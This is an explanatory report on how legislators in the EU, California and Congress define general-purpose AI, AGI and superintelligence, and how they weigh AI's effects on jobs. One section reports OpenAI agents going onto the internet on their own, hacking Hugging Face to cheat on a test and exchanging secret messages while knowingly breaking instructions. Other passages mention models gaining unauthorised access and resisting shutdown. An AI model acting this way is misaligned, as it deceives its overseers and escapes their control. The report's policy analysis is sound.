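# How regulators understand highly capable general AI and decide what to regulate

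## What does a law about general AI have to decide?

General-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) is software that can do many kinds of task, such as writing, programming, translating and interpreting images, whereas earlier AI programs mostly did one. Governments have started to write laws specifically for it. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has rules for both general-purpose models and particular uses of AI. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on the most capable models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

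Regulators usually know what a product is for and can test it against that purpose. But a general model can teach fractions, break into a server or draft a reply to a patient with chest pain, and its abilities change from year to year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed evidence from before December 2025, found that leading systems could pass licensing exams in law and medicine. They could also reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Those findings are already out of date, because AI made striking advances over the following year in fields from mathematics to coding, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). It also reports that some hypothetical risks became documented events when models found and exploited previously unknown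 software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

### Models and systems

A *model* is a trained set of numbers, called weights, that turns an input into an output. Each weight sets how strongly one unit affects another in a network of many layers. During training, the developer runs examples through the network, and an algorithm, not a programmer, adjusts the weights to reduce errors in the output. Bengio and colleagues explain that in an image model, the early layers may come to detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects.

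A language model gets its breadth from the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next fragment of text across a huge and varied collection of writing. The developer then adapts the model in a stage called post-training, for example to follow instructions or to work through intermediate steps before it answers. Bengio and colleagues found that recent gains came increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used. They estimated that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

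Much of that money pays for the arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The total number of these operations is called *training compute*, and it is usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Chip makers also quote FLOP per second, which measures speed. Lawmakers care about the total because, for a given type of model, more training compute generally means more capability, and because a company can measure it fairly easily.

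A model's weights alone are a very large file. People use the model through a *system*, which combines it with software, tools and an interface. Under *Recital 97*, part of the preamble to the European Union's AI Act, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) propose a working boundary in which the model is the trained weights plus the architecture, meaning the specification of how to compute with them. The system includes the system prompt, which is the standing instructions a company places before every conversation, and any database the software searches for material to use in an answer. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, changes the model because it alters the weights or adds to them. Filters that screen inputs and outputs are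 hard to classify because some are hand-written rules and others are small trained models. AI agents, which carry out work in many steps using tools and stored memory, are systems, a view the European Commission shares in its guidance on the Act.

Legal texts distinguish less clearly between AI models and AI systems. Sun and colleagues collected definitions from laws, standards and academic papers and found 83 for "AI system" and related terms, compared with 43 for "AI model". The EU AI Act's list of definitions, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a general-purpose AI model as an AI model with certain features but doesn't define "AI model". California's 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, defines the term as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The EU uses nearly the same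 words to define an AI *system*.

This can decide who goes to prison. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a companionship app, of producing obscene materials for profit. They had built the app on another company's language model and argued that producing explicit content was an inherent ability of that model. According to Sun and colleagues, the court focused instead on how the developers had altered system prompts, weakened safety constraints and designed the app to draw users into explicit exchanges.

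An Italian case shows the opposite difficulty. In 2023 the country's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train its underlying model, then let the service return after OpenAI added disclosures. The disclosures changed the system, but any personal data the model's weights had absorbed may well have stayed there.

### The chain from chip to user

A general model reaches the public through a chain of organisations. A chip maker designs and sells specialised processors. A cloud provider installs thousands of them in data centres and rents out the computing capacity. A *developer* uses that capacity to train the model. Another company builds a product on the model, often by sending it requests over the internet without holding the weights. A *deployer*, such as a school, a hospital or a bank, uses the product in its own work, and the user is the person who interacts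 with it. One firm can have several of these roles. A developer that sells its own chatbot has also built the product, and many developers use their models heavily inside the company.

Under EU law, a "provider" is whoever puts a model or system on the market under its own name, and a "downstream provider" is a company that integrates a model into a system. A "deployer" is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. A school that gives pupils an AI tutor is therefore a deployer, but a parent who uses the same tutor at home is not.

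A company's role can also change. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance*, point out that under the AI Act a deployer can become a provider, with a provider's heavier obligations, by putting its own name on a high-risk system, significantly modifying one, or using a general-purpose AI for a high-risk activity such as recruitment or medical diagnosis. It was less clear when fine-tuning makes a company the provider of a model. On one reading of the Act, any fine-tuning does, however slight. Hacker and colleagues preferred a narrower reading, on which only changes that significantly alter the risks count, such as removing safety layers. An earlier Californian bill treated anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning as a developer. That threshold is easy to apply, but it misses cheap modifications that make a model dangerous. The European Commission issued guidelines on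 the question in July 2025, but Sun and colleagues think some doubt remains because the guidelines still do not clearly define what a model is.

### Harm, target, trigger and duty

Any law about general AI has to settle four things: the *harm* it aims to prevent, the *target* (the person or thing it regulates), the *trigger* (the test for whether a given target is covered), and the *duty* (what the law requires someone to do). Only people and organisations can obey a law, so even when the target is a model or a chip, a person or organisation must be responsible for it.

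Which harm to prevent, who has duties, and what brings them under the law are separate decisions, though political debate tends to treat them as one, as if a law against AI-assisted weapons must be a law about weapon makers. SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online collection of AI laws, shows this separation. It addresses catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a model does one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological or chemical weapon. The person building the weapon would be a user, possibly one unknown to the company, but the duties fall on the developer. The law covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and the heavier duties apply only to those with annual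 revenue above $500 million.

The duties are mostly about information. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it, summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law does not specify which safeguards the developer must adopt. A company takes on these duties because of the amount of computation used to train one model, and their purpose is to prevent harm that a third party might cause with it.

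Lawmakers can change any one of the four without changing the others. The table compares SB 53 with two parts of the AI Act and a proposal for cloud providers by Toner and Fist, who ran a series of expert workshops in 2023 on regulating advanced AI.

| Rule | Harm | Target | Trigger | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Mass casualties or very large property damage | Developer | Training compute of a model, plus revenue for the heavier duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents |
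| AI Act, high-risk systems | Damage to health, safety or fundamental rights | Provider and deployer of the system | The use, such as recruitment | For the provider, show that the system meets set requirements |
| AI Act, models with systemic risk | Large-scale damage to public health, security, rights or society | Provider of the model | Capabilities on a par with the most advanced models | Assess and mitigate the risks |
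| Customer checks | Severe harm from models that escape official notice | Cloud provider | A customer's use of very large amounts of computing | Identify the customer and obtain a statement of planned use |

### One model, three uses

Suppose that a single model, with identical weights, sits inside a tutoring app, a coding agent and a tool that drafts medical advice.

With the tutor, the likely harms are wrong explanations and pupils who let the software do their thinking. The company that wrote the app's instructions and the school that decides when children may use it can do the most about these harms, so rules for either make sense. The developer may not know that a request comes from a ten-year-old. SB 53 isn't relevant here, because a bad lesson doesn't physically injure anyone. But when a child uses a general chatbot directly at home, no school or app company is involved. The only business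 left to regulate is the one that runs the chatbot, which is often the developer.

The coding agent is different because the worrying ability, finding and exploiting flaws in other people's software, is in the model's weights, so every product built on the model has it. A deployer can and should restrict which files and networks the agent may access, but only the developer can test the model before anyone else has it, and some of the danger arises before release. SB 53 therefore covers a developer's use of its own model before or without releasing it, and requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in that use. The AI Act, by contrast, exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model or system reaches the market or enters service, according to Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, a copy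 of the Act as amended to July 2026. But SB 53 counts a cyberattack towards catastrophic risk when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so that clause appears not to cover a criminal who closely directs the agent at every step.

If a doctor reads AI-drafted medical advice before it goes out, a regulated person is already involved. A rule could bind the doctor, the clinic or the company that sells the drafting tool. In the EU, a clinic that uses a general chatbot for diagnosis may become a provider. When no clinic is involved and a patient types symptoms into a general product that its maker never offered as a medical device, the case resembles that of the child at home.

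A rule for developers reaches further than a rule for deployers, because a handful of developers can change the model behind all three products at once. But developers know less than the thousands of schools, firms and clinics further down the chain about what the model is doing and for whom. Hacker and colleagues note that the main developers are in the United States and China, which leaves most other countries as "deployer states". Such a country can write rules for foreign developers as well as for its own hospitals. If it is small, though, it can enforce the rules for its hospitals but will struggle to enforce those for foreign developers.

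### The possible targets

Legislators have four broad choices of target. Use-based regulation places duties on people who use AI for particular purposes, such as screening job applicants, whichever model they use. Rules can also apply to models, selected by their training compute or capabilities. Entity-based regulation applies to certain kinds of company and covers their conduct as a whole. Finally, rules can apply to the chips and data centres that developers need to train models.

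The second of these, in its current form, comes largely from a 2023 white paper by 24 authors from AI companies, universities and policy institutes. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) used the term "frontier AI" for highly capable foundation models (the usual American name for general-purpose models) that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. It gave three reasons for treating such models separately: dangerous abilities can appear without warning and go unnoticed, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse once a model is in wide use, and models spread quickly. All three are reasons to act early, while the developer still has the only copy. The paper proposed safety standards, registration and reporting to inform governments about upcoming models, and some means of enforcement, possibly including licences. It conceded that its definition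 was too imprecise for a statute, and suggested, as a first approach, identifying the models by the very large amount of computing used to train them.

Toner and Fist noticed that "frontier" had two meanings. It could mean the models at the leading edge, a group that changes every few months, or every model above some fixed level of danger, which would in time include many that are far behind the edge. They preferred the first meaning, and thought governments could enact reporting requirements sooner than other rules. The duties in SB 53 are close to what they advised. Its definition falls between the two meanings, because it uses a fixed compute figure but tells a state agency to recommend updates every year to keep up with the technology.

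Toner and Fist also warned against expecting too much from any frontier law, because algorithmic discrimination, disinformation and job losses do not come mainly from the most advanced systems. A law that covers only the top few models stops applying to an AI tutor or a medical drafting tool once its maker switches to a cheaper model outside that group, which leaves the product to other rules.

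## How do lawmakers picture AI that could do most intellectual work?

Lawmakers picture general AI in several ways. The AI Act's drafters pictured an unusually versatile product. President Trump and defence officials describe a strategic technology that the United States must master before its rivals do. Politicians who worry about employment see a substitute for workers, and others in Congress picture an agent that could escape its makers' control. One politician can hold several of these views at once. Each view makes some rules seem obvious and others irrelevant, and legal texts contain wording that reflects each one.

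### A product with many uses

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. ChatGPT, which has no fixed purpose and so did not fit this scheme, appeared in late 2022 while the draft was still under negotiation. *Lineage Entries*, a set of annotated legal definitions by Lenhart, Adams and colleagues, describes the debate that followed. The European Parliament wanted public disclosures for all foundation models. The Council, which represents the member states, preferred a code of conduct that companies would apply to themselves, because it feared that regulation would hold back young European firms. The Commission proposed heavier duties for the most capable models, and the final Act takes a similar tiered approach.

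Under the Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be built into a variety of systems by other companies. The definition contains no comparison with people and no mention of danger. It describes a component, and the basic duties resemble those of a component supplier. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

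The word "competently" is hard to interpret. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 offer a rule of thumb that a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. A model above that threshold is still too narrow if it can only transcribe speech or compose music. The guidelines don't explain how well a model must perform a task to perform it competently. In his commentary on the guidelines, Stan Adams of the Wikimedia Foundation also objects that the word implies only competent models pose risks worth regulating, although incompetence is often the reason for regulating humans.

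California's SB 53 uses the American term "foundation model". The developer must have trained the model on a broad data set and designed it "for generality of output", and the model must be adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A model built for one narrow job that turned out to be good at everything might fail this test, but it would pass the EU's, which requires a model to display generality whether or not the developer intended it. The difference matters little as long as the leading developers advertise how general their models are. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology also expects disputes over "broad" and "wide range", since the law doesn't quantify either.

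A 2023 executive order by President Biden, which the Trump administration revoked in January 2025, started from the same idea but narrowed it to dangerous capabilities. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that had at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, weights) and that performed well at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health, or could easily be modified to do so. A model met this definition even if its developer had added safeguards. The order's examples included helping non-experts acquire chemical or nuclear weapons and evading human control through deception. Ranjit Singh of the research institute Data & Society calls this a shift from regulating what AI does to governing what it can do.

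### A technology to win with

In November 2025 a U.S. senator introduced *S.Res. 490* (2025), a resolution on ensuring that the United States "achieves and maintains artificial intelligence dominance". Trump went further in September 2026, telling the United Nations General Assembly, "We will only encourage superintelligence," according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. People who see AI this way want the government to buy it, plan for it and keep it from adversaries, and they regard domestic limits as a handicap. Trump's safety measures are voluntary. Under a June 2026 order, developers may share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

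Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who wants to ban superintelligence, also uses military language. In an interview in WYSO's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026), he called it "an AI superweapon". But he takes Cold War arms control as his model, and compared the contest with China to a race in which whoever crosses the finish line falls off a cliff. Casar and Trump agree that the technology would be immensely powerful, but most of their disagreement over regulation comes from differing views on whether the winner could control it.

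Lawmakers' strategic view of AI has also put the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) into a statute. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the annual defence authorisation act that became law in December 2025, orders the Secretary of Defense to create a committee of senior officials. The committee must write policy for systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence", forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, and study what adversaries might do with it.

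Section 1535 defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI. An earlier bill, *Senate Bill 2604*, which Senator Mike Rounds introduced in July 2025, proposed nearly the same committee with the same deadlines. It defined AGI as systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". In Section 1535, Congress dropped that definition, took AGI out of the committee's name, and added passages on reducing risk and on humans' ability to override an AI. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, uses what it takes to be the common meaning of AGI, which is AI that could automate most of the jobs that now require human thinking.

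The missing definition matters little here, because the law requires the defence department only to do some planning and finish a report by 31 January 2027. It requires nothing of anyone else, so no company needs to know whether its model is an AGI. The same gap would be unacceptable in a criminal statute. A more practical problem is that the committee has no dedicated staff or budget, as Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA*. They add that by the end of June 2026 no public document showed whether the committee existed. They also contrast the act's attention to security risks with a January memo in which Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend.

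### A substitute for workers

Defining AGI by the jobs it could do suits politicians concerned mainly with employment. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, has proposed a National Workforce Transition Fund, which would pay for "workforce retraining", tuition and grants to employers that keep their staff, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), an overview by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Such bills deal with what happens to people after a company adopts AI, so they hardly need to define the model. Singh advises against using the 2023 dual-use definition for laws about labour displacement, because a model can replace clerks without helping anyone make weapons.

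### An agent that may escape

The most drastic proposals come from people who fear that AI will act on its own. In the WYSO interview, Casar described superintelligence as "impossible for us to control, able to defy commands to be turned off". Much of the evidence for this fear dates from the summer of 2026. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, the two sponsors said that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own in July and sent one another tens of thousands of secret messages. The company took nearly two weeks to discover this activity.

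The agents were trying to cheat on a test, a far more mundane goal than overthrowing a government. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), they hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find the answers to an assignment, and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. The incident is still decent evidence of a control problem, since OpenAI neither intended the behaviour nor noticed it in time.

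A natural response to the danger of a machine that won't stop is to give somebody the power to stop it, and Crowell & Moring list several bills of this kind. The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu, would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Risk Evaluation Act, a U.S. Senate bill from the Republican Josh Hawley, would put the check before deployment. Nobody could deploy an advanced system without complying with a federal evaluation programme, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

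Britain and China have both voiced the fear that humans could lose control of AI. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported that Britain has its own bill to ban superintelligent AI. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, prefers to begin with international principles. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the Prime Minister's Office on 30 November 2026, he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. That month Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that rapidly self-improving AI could threaten human survival. The essay is not policy, but if Beijing shares its concerns, that weakens Trump's argument that slowing down would let China win the race.

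### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Sanders, an independent from Vermont, had already tried to slow AI down in March 2026, when he introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). It would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law protecting the public from AI. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) sets out the bill's findings, which quote an open letter that called on laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The findings also quote a call by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, among others, to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be safe. That call became the core of the bill that Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September.

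The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban superintelligence and also ban systems that show a "precursor" trait. It would pause the development of other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules. After that, such systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. Companies could lose their authorisation to operate, and the government could seize intellectual property connected with a violation, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The bill was still in committee in November.

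These penalties make the definition very important, and the sponsors have published two versions of it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the one-page summary Sanders and Casar released when they announced the bill on 3 September, defined superintelligence as a system with capabilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or one that "can easily be modified" to have them. Their press release on the day of introduction, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, set a higher threshold. It described a system that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains" and omitted the phrase about easy modification. Under both versions, a system also qualifies if it has the capabilities to disempower humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

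The table sets these wordings beside the earlier definitions.

| Term and text | How many tasks | How well | What else counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI model, EU AI Act | "a wide range of distinct tasks" | "competently" | Others can build it into many systems |
| Foundation model, SB 53 | "a wide range of distinctive tasks" | No standard | Broad training data; designed for generality |
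| AGI, Senate Bill 2604 | "most cognitive tasks" | "match or exceed human intelligence" | "potential" is enough |
| AGI, section 1535 | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined |
| Superintelligence, summary of 3 September | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | "match or exceed" human performance | Easy modification; or the ability to disempower humanity |
| Superintelligence, release of 23 September | "most domains" | "exceeds" human performance | Or the ability to destroy or disempower humanity |

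The first summary set a lower bar for superintelligence than Rounds had set for general intelligence, because it required a broad range of tasks rather than most tasks. Its definition is also uncomfortably close to the European definition of an ordinary general-purpose model. If "competently" means about as well as a person, the two definitions cover much the same models, which would lead to paperwork under the European legal system and prison under the American one. The September 23 version avoids these problems, at least on paper, because it requires a system to outperform humans at most tasks rather than match them at many.

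### Does any current system qualify?

Whether an AI system exceeds human performance depends first on which human is the standard. If the standard is an ordinary adult, a prosecutor would have a reasonable case that the leading models of late 2026 exceed it in many domains. They write software and solve complicated problems at an expert level, and models a year older could already pass licensing exams in law and medicine. The case would be stronger if the standard were any single person across all fields, because nobody is at once a competent lawyer, physician, programmer and translator.

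If the standard is the best specialist in each field, no current system qualifies. Even Dwarkesh Patel, an AI podcast host who expects very fast progress, thought this was still ahead when he wrote *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* in November (Patel, 2026). He thought that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away, and possibly only months, and he expected AI to equal the best experts in every field by 2030. So whether the ban would cover several commercial products today or none depends on what "human" means.

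Deciding whether AI can handle "most" cognitive domains requires a list of domains, and the choice of list could determine the answer. AI does better if each branch of mathematics is a separate domain than if mathematics counts once, beside nursing, teaching and negotiation. A list of occupations would give a different answer from a list of university subjects. It is also unclear whether "cognitive" includes a plumber's judgement about a leak, which is certainly intellectual work but depends on hands and eyes.

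"Easily modified" was the vaguest phrase in the first summary. The 2023 executive order had used almost the same words, though only to decide whose models warranted closer government attention. A modification might mean cheap fine-tuning, removing safety training, or connecting the model to software that lets it work for hours unattended. The earlier Californian bill set a $10 million figure for fine-tuning, which at least gave developers something to check. Ease of modification also depends on access. Anyone with modest skill can modify a model whose weights have been published, but only the developer can retrain a model that it keeps on its own servers. To make the phrase usable, a drafter would have to state whose effort counts and how much.

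The alternative test, whether an AI has the ability to disempower humanity, does not require comparing AI with people. Nobody can test for this ability directly, because a successful demonstration would be a catastrophe. A regulator would have to infer it from lesser abilities, which is presumably why the bill also includes precursor abilities.

### The precursor traits

The bill defines a precursor characteristic as one that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. The first is an ability to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development. Others, as paraphrased by the law firm Crowell & Moring, are the ability to access secured digital or physical systems without authorisation and to keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down. Casar has said the bill would also halt the capacity to develop biochemical weapons. The law firm presents these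 traits as the definition of superintelligence itself, although the bill treats them as precursors. The mistake is understandable, because the bill would also outlaw a system with even one of them.

Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, argues that this makes the bill a ban on AI already in use. The prohibition covers anyone who develops, possesses, funds or deploys such a system, including inside a company. In their press release, the sponsors said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI", which match two of the traits. Schlangen objects in general to punishing people for what a system could do rather than for harm it has done, and adds that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

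The first trait is the easiest to check. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites reports from two AI laboratories. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI systems were completing 26% of its internal AI research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. In September OpenAI reported systems that routinely finish research tasks that would take its staff days. Schlangen also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI helped with the research. Doubling may or may not count as "greatly" accelerating. But Schlangen notes that "automate" has no such qualifier, and a system that does a quarter of the work with only high-level supervision has automated part of it.

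Schlangen and the sponsors disagree less than they appear to about whether the bill's text covers current AI. Schlangen thinks this coverage discredits the bill, but it is much of what the sponsors want. They cited research automation and hacking as reasons to pass the bill, Casar wants such capabilities halted "immediately", and the new department would supervise their removal from existing systems. A defender of the bill could fairly read "the process" as the whole process, which nobody has automated yet, but the sponsors have not relied on that reading.

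The critics have a good complaint about how the sponsors promote the bill. Casar told WYSO listeners that it "isn't bold" and cited a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive think tank, in which about 70% of Americans supported an immediate ban on superintelligence. Those respondents were presumably thinking of a future machine. The poll doesn't show that they would outlaw the coding agents companies use now, which a precursor ban could well do. Common Dreams reported that Sanders answered the charge of alarmism by saying he would rather be "an alarmist than a father or grandfather who is asleep at the wheel". That is an argument for acting early, but it doesn't settle which systems the law should cover.

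### Banning self-improvement

In November Casar moved to a narrower proposal, a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI builds better AI, which then does the same. He thought it might even attract Republicans. Ro Khanna, a Californian Democrat who co-sponsored the superintelligence bill, plans to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place, with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems. Abdul El-Sayed, newly elected to the Senate from Michigan, also wants a ban. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would only require developers to report "unsafe recursive self-improvement" promptly.

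The case for such a ban is that a legislature taking two years to pass a bill could not respond to automated AI research once it had started. GovAI warns that this research could compress years of AI progress into months or less, because laboratories could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the thousands who now work at the frontier. But a ban would also delay AI's benefits.

A narrower bill would still need to define "recursive self-improvement". Schlangen points out that the term occurs only once in the Sanders–Casar text, which never defines it, and people use it in different ways. Common Dreams describes it as models building more advanced versions of themselves "without human input". A company could escape a ban in those words by having one engineer approve each step. Crowell & Moring describe it as AI systems designing more capable AI systems, whether or not humans are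 involved, which could cover much of what the laboratories already do. A workable rule would have to specify how much human direction is enough to avoid the ban, and inspectors would have to verify it inside companies, because the work happens before anything reaches the public.

### What do policymakers believe?

Bills and speeches are a biased sample of what legislators think, because politicians write them for an audience. Krafft and colleagues made a more systematic comparison in *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2020), surveying AI researchers and reviewing policy documents. Researchers tended to favour definitions based on what a system technically does, while definitions in the policy documents more often compared machines with human thinking or behaviour. Krafft and colleagues worried that comparisons with humans would lead regulators to focus on hypothetical future technology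 rather than software already in use.

The American definitions of AGI and superintelligence fit that pattern, but the EU's definition of a general-purpose model does not. In 2020, a law covering AI that could match a person at a broad range of intellectual tasks would have applied to almost nothing, because hardly any product could do that, but by late 2026 similar wording may cover too much.

Public polls are better evidence of the pressure on legislators than of what legislators believe. In a September 2026 survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Democrats will control Congress from January, but AP found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law. Trump, who has encouraged "self-policing" by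 the industry, will still be able to veto any bill Congress passes.

Politicians do not share a vocabulary for AI. In the UN speech where he promised to encourage superintelligence, Trump also announced that US government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", because "artificial" makes it sound fake. Common Dreams inferred that he did not know the word already had a technical meaning. If agencies follow the instruction, federal documents will apply the term to all AI, including spam filters, while Sanders and Casar use it for a machine they want to outlaw.

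## How do lawmakers reason about AI replacing human work?

Most safety laws address failures, but AI can eliminate jobs without failing. If a model helps someone build a weapon, a safeguard has failed and lawmakers can require a better one. When an insurer buys an AI service to handle claims and then lays off forty clerks, the service is working as its developer and buyer intended, and a more reliable version would let the insurer lay off more people.

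The losses are also hard to find. Many employers may each cut a few jobs or not replace people who leave, so there is no single incident to report to the state within 15 days. Job losses can also have several causes at once. Oracle's workforce fell from 162,000 to 141,000 over its last financial year, according to National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026), and the company's annual filing discussed its adoption of AI separately. Nobody outside Oracle can tell how many of those 21,000 jobs AI replaced, and Oracle may not know either.

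### What happens to the displaced worker?

Proposals on AI and jobs rest on one of two assumptions. The first is that AI will automate some tasks and workers will move on to others. A claims clerk, for example, reads forms, checks policies and calms angry customers. If software takes over the reading, claims become cheaper to process, the insurer may sell more policies, and the clerk spends more time on disputes. Automation also leads to new tasks. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo set out this account in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), and argued that new tasks have historically offset much of the work lost to machines.

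Under the second assumption, a general system can also do the new tasks. Earlier machines each did one kind of work, and engineers needed years to build one for a new kind, which gave people time to retrain. A general model may need only new instructions. The clerk who moves to disputes could lose that work to the same model a year later. That would leave manual jobs, jobs in which customers want a person, and jobs that the law reserves for licensed professionals.

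The second assumption doesn't necessarily mean mass unemployment. Computing capacity is limited, so companies may use AI where its advantage is greatest and keep hiring people for the rest. But AI would still limit pay, because few employers will pay a person $60,000 for work that software does equally well for $20,000. Retraining can do little to raise that limit.

Politicians often warn that AI will replace whole occupations but propose laws suited to ordinary layoffs. California state senator Eloise Gómez Reyes wrote that AI can "automate entire occupations almost overnight", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of her bill, *SB 951* (2026). But the bill provides for 60 days' notice and a referral to job-search services. Senator Mark Warner predicts significant displacement in traditional white-collar work within two to five years,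 according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026). He also expects AI to create new kinds of jobs eventually, and complains about the lack of good data on the period in between, according to World Journal's *擔心AI讓大批勞工丟工作 民主黨參議員提案擴大失業保險*, which relays a New York Times report from October 2026.

Experts and executives also disagree about how AI will affect work. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) reported that experts thought changes to workers' tasks might matter more than mass unemployment. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has predicted that AI will mainly assist American workers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years.

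### What has happened to jobs so far

The strongest evidence that chatbots have had little effect on the labor market comes from Denmark. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, teachers and software developers, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots had no significant effect on either in any occupation, and the estimates ruled out average effects larger than about 1%. Workers saved only about 3% of their hours.

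*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. It found that between late 2022 and July 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The study controlled for shocks that hit a whole firm, such as falling sales, so a general slump in technology is a less likely explanation. It cannot rule out every other reason firms might have stopped hiring junior programmers in those years.

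Both results can be true, since a firm can keep its current staff's pay the same while hiring fewer beginners. Both also predate the AI agents of 2026, which can finish work that would take a skilled person a day, so a finding that chatbots changed little by 2024 is weak evidence about those agents.

Employers' own explanations are more recent but less reliable. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, counted 142,393 US job cuts that employers attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025. These made up 21% of all announced cuts in 2026 (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). Consumer-goods makers and insurers had joined technology companies in citing AI. Yet 59% of the 1,000 hiring managers in a Resume.org survey, cited by the California committee, admitted that they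 emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders".

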